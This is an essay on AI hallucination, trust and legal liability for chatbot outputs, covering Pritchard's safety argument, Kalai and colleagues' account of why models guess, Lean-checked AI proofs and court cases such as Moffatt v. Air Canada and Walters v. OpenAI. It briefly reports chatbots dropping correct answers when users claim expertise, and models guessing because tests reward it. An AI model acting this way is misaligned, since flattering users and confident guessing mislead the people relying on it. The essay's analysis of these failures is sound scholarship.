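Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that a very good record isn't enough to make generative AI trustworthy. He accepts that it is reliable, meaning usually right, but thinks it is "unsafe", meaning that it could easily have been wrong. A parachute with a design fault might open 99 per cent of the time and still nearly fail on every jump. Likewise, someone with a lottery ticket can't know that she has lost from the long odds alone, but she can know it by reading the result in a good newspaper.

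Pritchard argues that simply trusting a chatbot can't provide knowledge, because knowledge has to be safe and chatbots are unsafe. His main evidence that they are unsafe is that they invent things and then readily admit the mistake when a user objects. He infers that they are indifferent to the truth. But chatbots also sometimes abandon correct answers when a user claims expertise, so a quick retraction may show only that post-training has made them agreeable. It is weak evidence of how the chatbot arrived at its first answer.

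Safety also varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Even if one had been right, the model could easily have given another, so a reader who believed it would have been right by luck. A model that names Gödel every time, however the user words the question, could not so easily have named someone else. Pritchard's argument is therefore convincing for the birthday answer but much less so for the Gödel answer.

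A reader can test for this kind of fragility by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, the reader has good reason to doubt the claim. Agreement is weaker evidence that the claim is true, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Consistency matters more when nobody can check the answer, as with advice about which of two jobs to take, because there is no record of right and wrong answers to consult. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for such cases, which classifies a recommendation by how the model behaves. The paper notes that models' judgements can change with details that seem irrelevant. If a chatbot recommended a different job when the user changed only her name, she would have a reason to ignore both recommendations.

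Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they have independent support for its output. A reliable history of logic would be enough support for the sentence about Peano.

### Why models produce false answers

Kalai and colleagues try to explain why models invent facts. They argue that some errors would be expected after pretraining even if the training text contained no mistakes. To show this, they compare producing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

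Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are randomly chosen errors. One can use a language model to take this test by labelling a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the chance that the model generates an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, we should expect it to generate false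 ones often.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the result gives a more concrete prediction. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all.

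This explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but often make mistakes about the birthdays of less famous people. The same should hold in the history of logic, where thousands of texts credit Gödel with the incompleteness theorems but only one may record who proved a minor lemma in 1954.

The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers questions from a stored list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of how people write. Post-training could move a language model some way towards this system's behaviour, so Kalai and colleagues also have to explain why models still guess afterwards.

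"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, even a random guess at someone's birthday raises a model's expected score, so a model that always guesses when unsure will on average outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

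This is good evidence that the tests reward guessing, but less direct evidence that they *cause* models to guess, because developers also train models on people's ratings and other rewards. Establishing the cause would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they guessed.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to score it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

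p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points when t is 0.9.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about who proved what. Eighty concern well-known theorems, and it gets 78 of them right. The other 20 concern obscure theorems, and it gets 12 right. Its overall accuracy of 90 per cent is misleading for almost every user, because they can expect a right answer 97.5 per cent of the time for a well-known theorem but only 60 per cent of the time for an obscure one.

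Now suppose the chatbot declines to answer ten of the obscure questions, including seven that it would have got wrong. It gives 90 answers, of which 87 are right, so its reliability rises to about 97 per cent. The number of false answers falls from ten to three. Yet on an ordinary test its score falls from 90 to 87, because it has given up three right answers. Penalties reverse the ranking:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it declines ten |
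|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 60 |

The chatbot would have got three of the ten declined questions right, so declining them pays whenever the threshold is above 0.3.

The improvement depends on the chatbot declining questions it would have answered wrongly. If it had declined ten obscure questions at random, it would on average have avoided only four wrong answers. Then 84 of its 90 answers would have been right, or about 93 per cent.

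The example also shows why calibration isn't enough. Since 60 per cent of the obscure answers are right, a chatbot that gave each of them 60 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help in deciding which to withhold.

Published measurements suggest that post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title. A reader can't infer from either result how often today's models are wrong. To know that, she needs error rates for the version and tools she is using, on her kind of question.

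*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) treats reliability and calibration as central questions because models increasingly select the information people receive. Web search can help, but when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for guessing.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check an answer without relying on the model's record. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Mathematicians had had only a day to check the papers, so three withdrawals out of 722 shouldn't be read as an error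 rate.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify everything, so mathematicians normally have to take many of one another's results on trust. Lean lets them check some of those results by machine instead. If it accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote the proof understood it, or whether the model's words meant anything.

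Lean itself can have faults, and AI agents have become good at finding them. Lean's developers dealt with bugs in its proof checker in August 2026 and then added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. A second version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first. Two checkers are better evidence than one only if they are unlikely to share a fault. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the checker's creator, recounts how mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

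However many checkers accept a proof, someone still has to find out what it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The writer may have intended to state Fermat's theorem, but the code's meaning depends on Lean's definitions.

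That statement is false, so no correct checker would accept a proof of it. A proof of a true but different statement is more likely to mislead a reader. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that Lean had verified the conjecture.

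An expert can usually compare a short statement with the theorem it is supposed to express, but this is much harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the theorem could be proved from them.

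That is evidence, because a mistake in a definition will often make a theorem false, as including 0 does with Fermat's Last Theorem. But some mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If the definition of a simple group accidentally fitted no group, every simple group would trivially be on the list. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who understood what the definition was supposed to cover would notice the problem.

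Most factual claims can't be checked the way Lean checks proofs. Lean can verify a proof of the incompleteness theorem, but it can't verify that Gödel, rather than Peano, was the first to prove it.

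## Who answers for a false output

If a student copies "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" into an essay, her teacher can ask where she got it, correct her and take off a mark. The teacher can do this because the student asserted the sentence. If the student had read it aloud to test a microphone, it would have meant the same thing, but nobody would have asked for her evidence.

### Assertion as a commitment

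Many philosophers think that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list what people normally expect of someone who asserts a claim:

1. She will defend it against reasonable challenges.
2. She will explain why she thinks it is true.
3. She won't flatly contradict it a moment later.
4. She will withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

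Speakers owe the truth of their claims to the particular people they tell. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays. She owes it to you to be right, so if you find the bank shut, you can complain to her in a way that a passer-by can't.

Chatbots meet these expectations imperfectly, but to a degree that Williams and Bayne find impressive. People also treat some outputs as claims and others as something else. A false sentence is a hallucination in an answer about history, but not in a short story the user requested. This gives some reason to think that chatbots assert things. But a system that outputs a defence when challenged is not yet answerable, because it must also be open to sanction.

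### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The first is that a system's outputs have the function of describing how things are. A model that has only learned to predict text fails this requirement, but one with post-training for correctness may meet it. The second is that the agents it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne report three conditions for this:

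1. Other people keep track of how credible the system is.
2. The system is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the system.

People can track how often a chatbot is right, and post-training adjusts models in response to people's ratings, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn deny that any current chatbot meets the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but pressing the button doesn't punish it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for lost credibility to be bad for it.

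The thermometer example shows that something can respond to feedback without being sanctioned. It is weaker evidence that chatbots can't assert, because a thermometer lacks most of what makes chatbots seem like speakers. It can't explain its readings or switch from stating facts to telling a story.

Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may only partly understand the word, and a reputation for inaccuracy would do her no real harm, but she is on the way to asserting things. Chatbots likewise have some features of assertion and others only to a degree. This describes a mixed case reasonably well, but it doesn't tell us who answers for a mistake. If a toddler tells a guest the wrong time for dinner, the guest will take it up with her parents.

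### Reference without answerability

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. A system is sensitive to a norm if it adjusts when it breaks the norm. An agent is responsible under the norm if she also recognises that it binds her and treats her claims as her own commitments. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The chatbot apologises and uses "Canberra" for the rest of the conversation, but it may output "Sydney" again in a new one. Leighton describes this as adjustment without ownership.

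Whether the relapse shows a lack of ownership depends on what the speaker is. On Chalmers's proposal, the speaker is tied to a single conversation, so the new conversation has a new speaker whom nobody has corrected. That answers Leighton's point about memory, but it makes sanctions harder to imagine. A reader may find the error only after closing the conversation, and any penalty would then fall on a different speaker.

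Leighton also argues that models merely generate statistically probable text. This premise comes close to the redescription fallacy, and the argument is better without it. A lasting correction has to come from someone who can change the system or its instructions, and at present that is usually a developer or a business. *Beyond Bullshit* makes the related argument that chatbots can offer only rote apologies because they lack the capacities that a real apology requires.

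Tortoreto (2026) argues in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* that answerability separates original from derived intentionality. Only a subject whom others can hold to its commitments has original intentionality. A model's intentionality is derived but "dynamic" because, unlike a printed page, the model produces new sentences to suit the context. Tortoreto calls models' lack of answerability the "answerability gap" and thinks that a system with a different architecture could in principle close it.

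This adds a third definition of original intentionality to those of Speaks and Keshet, but it appears to exclude toddlers, whose thoughts seem to be about things in their own right even though nobody can hold them to their commitments in the full sense. Separating aboutness from answerability is clearer. A frog's cells can misrepresent a bee as a fly, although nobody can demand reasons from the frog. Similarly, a chatbot's word "Peano" could refer to Peano, and one of its internal states could be wrong about him, without the chatbot being answerable to anyone.

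### Who else might answer

If the model can't answer for a false output, responsibility could fall on the developer, the business that deploys the model or the user who repeats the output. Leighton divides responsibility among them according to what each controls. Developers answer for the training data, for what training rewards and for how openly they describe the model's limits. Businesses answer for where they use the model and what safeguards they add, and users answer for what they check before relying on an output.

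Theories of meaning are a poor guide to this division:

- If "Peano" inherits its reference from earlier writers, those writers helped to give the chatbot's sentence its meaning. But most of them never credited him with Gödel's proof, and none of them should answer for a sentence that they didn't write.
- If the designers' aims give outputs their meaning, the developer looks more like the speaker. Yet a developer, like a thermometer's maker, vouches at most for the system in general.
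- If training gives internal states their functions, the theory can help to locate the fault. An investigator might find that the developer had rewarded convincing falsehoods, which would be a reason to blame the developer.
- If interpretationism is right, the model may have beliefs and intentions of its own. It would still have no money to pay compensation with.
- If readers supply the meaning, a reader who believes a false output might seem to have only herself to blame. But a business that puts a chatbot on its website expects customers to read the outputs as English.

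A popular alternative is to treat the chatbot as somebody's proxy. Philip Nickel gives the example, which Williams and Bayne retell, of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel similarly discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for them.

Williams and Bayne object that nobody has the father's role when the speaker is a general-purpose chatbot, because no person chose or approved the sentence about Peano. They also raise a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn about treating the chatbot as a proxy. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, but a chatbot does more than that. A proxy who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, so a chatbot acting as this kind of proxy would need the abilities that are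 in dispute.

Löhr concludes that chatbots create a "speech act responsibility gap". When a chatbot gives a user the wrong time for a film, she looks for someone who was responsible for telling her the right time. No human seems to have had that responsibility, and the chatbot seems incapable of bearing it. Löhr thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our idea of responsibility, and prefers to broaden it.

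These are good objections to the claim that a company *asserts* every sentence its chatbot produces, but they don't show that the company isn't responsible for those sentences. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for damage her dog does. A company can also owe something to a particular person, such as a customer. But it often can't give the reason for the chatbot's answer, as a speaker could for their own.

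### From "the model meant nothing" to "nobody said anything"

Someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view might reason as follows:

1. The model had no intentions, so its words meant nothing.
2. If its words meant nothing, the model said nothing.
3. The model produced the words and no person did.
4. Therefore, nobody said anything.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can say something with words she didn't produce. Suppose ants leave a trail on a shop window that looks like "Half price today", and the shopkeeper posts a photograph of it on the shop's website as an announcement. Although the ants have said nothing, the shopkeeper has announced a discount, and customers may fairly expect to get it.

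Unlike the shopkeeper, a business with a chatbot hasn't read the sentences before its customers do, so it is less clear that the business asserts each one. But if the shopkeeper had set up a camera to post whatever the ants wrote, not having read the posts wouldn't excuse her.

In other cases the conclusion may be true. If someone runs a model on her own laptop and it outputs the sentence about Peano, perhaps nobody has asserted anything. But if she then puts the sentence in an essay, she is asserting it herself.

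### A business and its chatbot

The best-known decision about a business's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied in time, but got no refund.

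Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

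To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

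Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't show whether it was a language model. The tribunal didn't need to know this to decide the case. The case is also evidence against a wide responsibility gap, because the airline owed a duty to Moffatt in particular and could compensate Moffatt for breaking it.

A German court has since rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a cosmetic medicine company's website chatbot allegedly told consumers that the company's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. A consumer organisation sued under the law on misleading commercial practices. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, held the doctors responsible regardless of what data had gone into it, and banned the false claims. The court allowed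 an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper reads the two cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for the output of chatbots on their websites. That reading goes too far for Moffatt's case, because the tribunal found Air Canada negligent. But it did so rather easily, without any evidence about how Air Canada had tested the chatbot.

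### Defamation and the reasonable reader

It is harder to hold a developer liable for a general-purpose chatbot. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

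The *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) treats OpenAI as the speaker, "acting via ChatGPT". It lists the requirements for a libel claim in Georgia: a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, communication to a third party, at least negligence by the defendant, and either special harm or a statement serious enough that the plaintiff needn't prove special harm.

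The first requirement concerns aboutness, since the statement has to be about the plaintiff. But the test in such cases, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) highlights, is whether readers could have "reasonably understood" the words "as describing actual facts". A court can apply this test to an output with only ersatz meaning, because the result depends on how readers understand the words.

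Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, on three separate grounds, which Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
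3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and had no right to other damages.

The first ground depends heavily on Riehl. The ABA Journal reports that he found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Someone who had never seen a chatbot invent a lawsuit might have believed it. Goldman points out that if warnings alone could defeat a claim, nobody could win a case of this kind. Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by admitting that it may not be true.

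Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Because she considered Walters a public figure, he also needed to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He said that OpenAI's warnings proved its knowledge. The judge pointed instead to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which its expert had described and Walters hadn't disputed with evidence.

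Actual malice is a state of mind, and a plaintiff must show that people at the company had it. A chatbot might have an internal state that marks an accusation as false, but even a perfect probe of that state would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the accusation, unless someone there had read the result.

### Newer cases

Judges have since allowed several American claims to continue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, but that case settled in August 2025 without a ruling on liability.

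Starbuck also has to prove actual malice. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes his "sensational" theory for doing so, in which the chatbot allegedly produced statements incriminating Google. If the evidence for what Google knew is the chatbot's output, that evidence has a weakness, because a system that can invent an accusation against Starbuck can also invent one against Google.

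James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, may have a more promising argument about fault. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. He also alleges that the false statements continued into late September 2026, long after he told Google about them.

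None of this is proven, and a refusal to dismiss a case doesn't mean that the plaintiff will win. But Keene's claim differs in an important way from that of Walters, who could show only that OpenAI knew its system made mistakes in general. If Keene can prove that he warned Google, the court can ask what the company did about a particular falsehood it knew of.

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026.

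These cases broadly support the view that courts ask how people would understand the words and whether a person or company is at fault, not whether the model has intentions, though the Hamm case shows that some laws require little or no fault. A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, comes closest to an exception. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. In 2025 the court declined to dismiss the suit on that ground and doubted that "words strung together" by a language model were speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which opposes that reasoning, notes that the case later settled.

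Even there, the judge didn't have to decide whether the model meant anything. The doubt about whether its output was speech helped the mother. If the output isn't speech, a company can't use the protection for speech as a defence, and it may still be liable for a dangerous product.

A California statute, AB 316, bars one version of Air Canada's argument. According to DLA Piper's summary, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were partly to blame.

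Users answer for what they repeat, especially when their profession requires them to check it. *Denotation Without Answerability* argues that the lawyer who cited the non-existent "Matter of Bourguignon" was answerable because a lawyer is supposed to find and read an opinion before relying on it. She could lose her licence, a penalty that could not apply to the model. Techdirt's *Senior English Judge Warns* reports that a senior English judge has warned lawyers they face "severe sanction" if they don't check citations from AI.

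### What product liability leaves uncovered

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. But its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, exclude information, such as the content of an e-book.

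The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot fits neither category neatly, because its answer is information but the software that generates it is a product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a user falls ill, the directive leaves room for her lawyer to argue that the software was defective and for the company to argue that the dose was mere information.

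Even if the user's lawyer is right, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to a reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Walters. People in their position have to rely on other law, such as consumer protection, negligence or defamation.

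Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, consider a broader duty on the companies that provide models. Without such a duty, many false outputs give nobody a legal claim. For example, if a model credits Peano with Gödel's proof and a student repeats this in her essay, nobody is injured or loses money, and the student is likely to be the only person who answers for the error.
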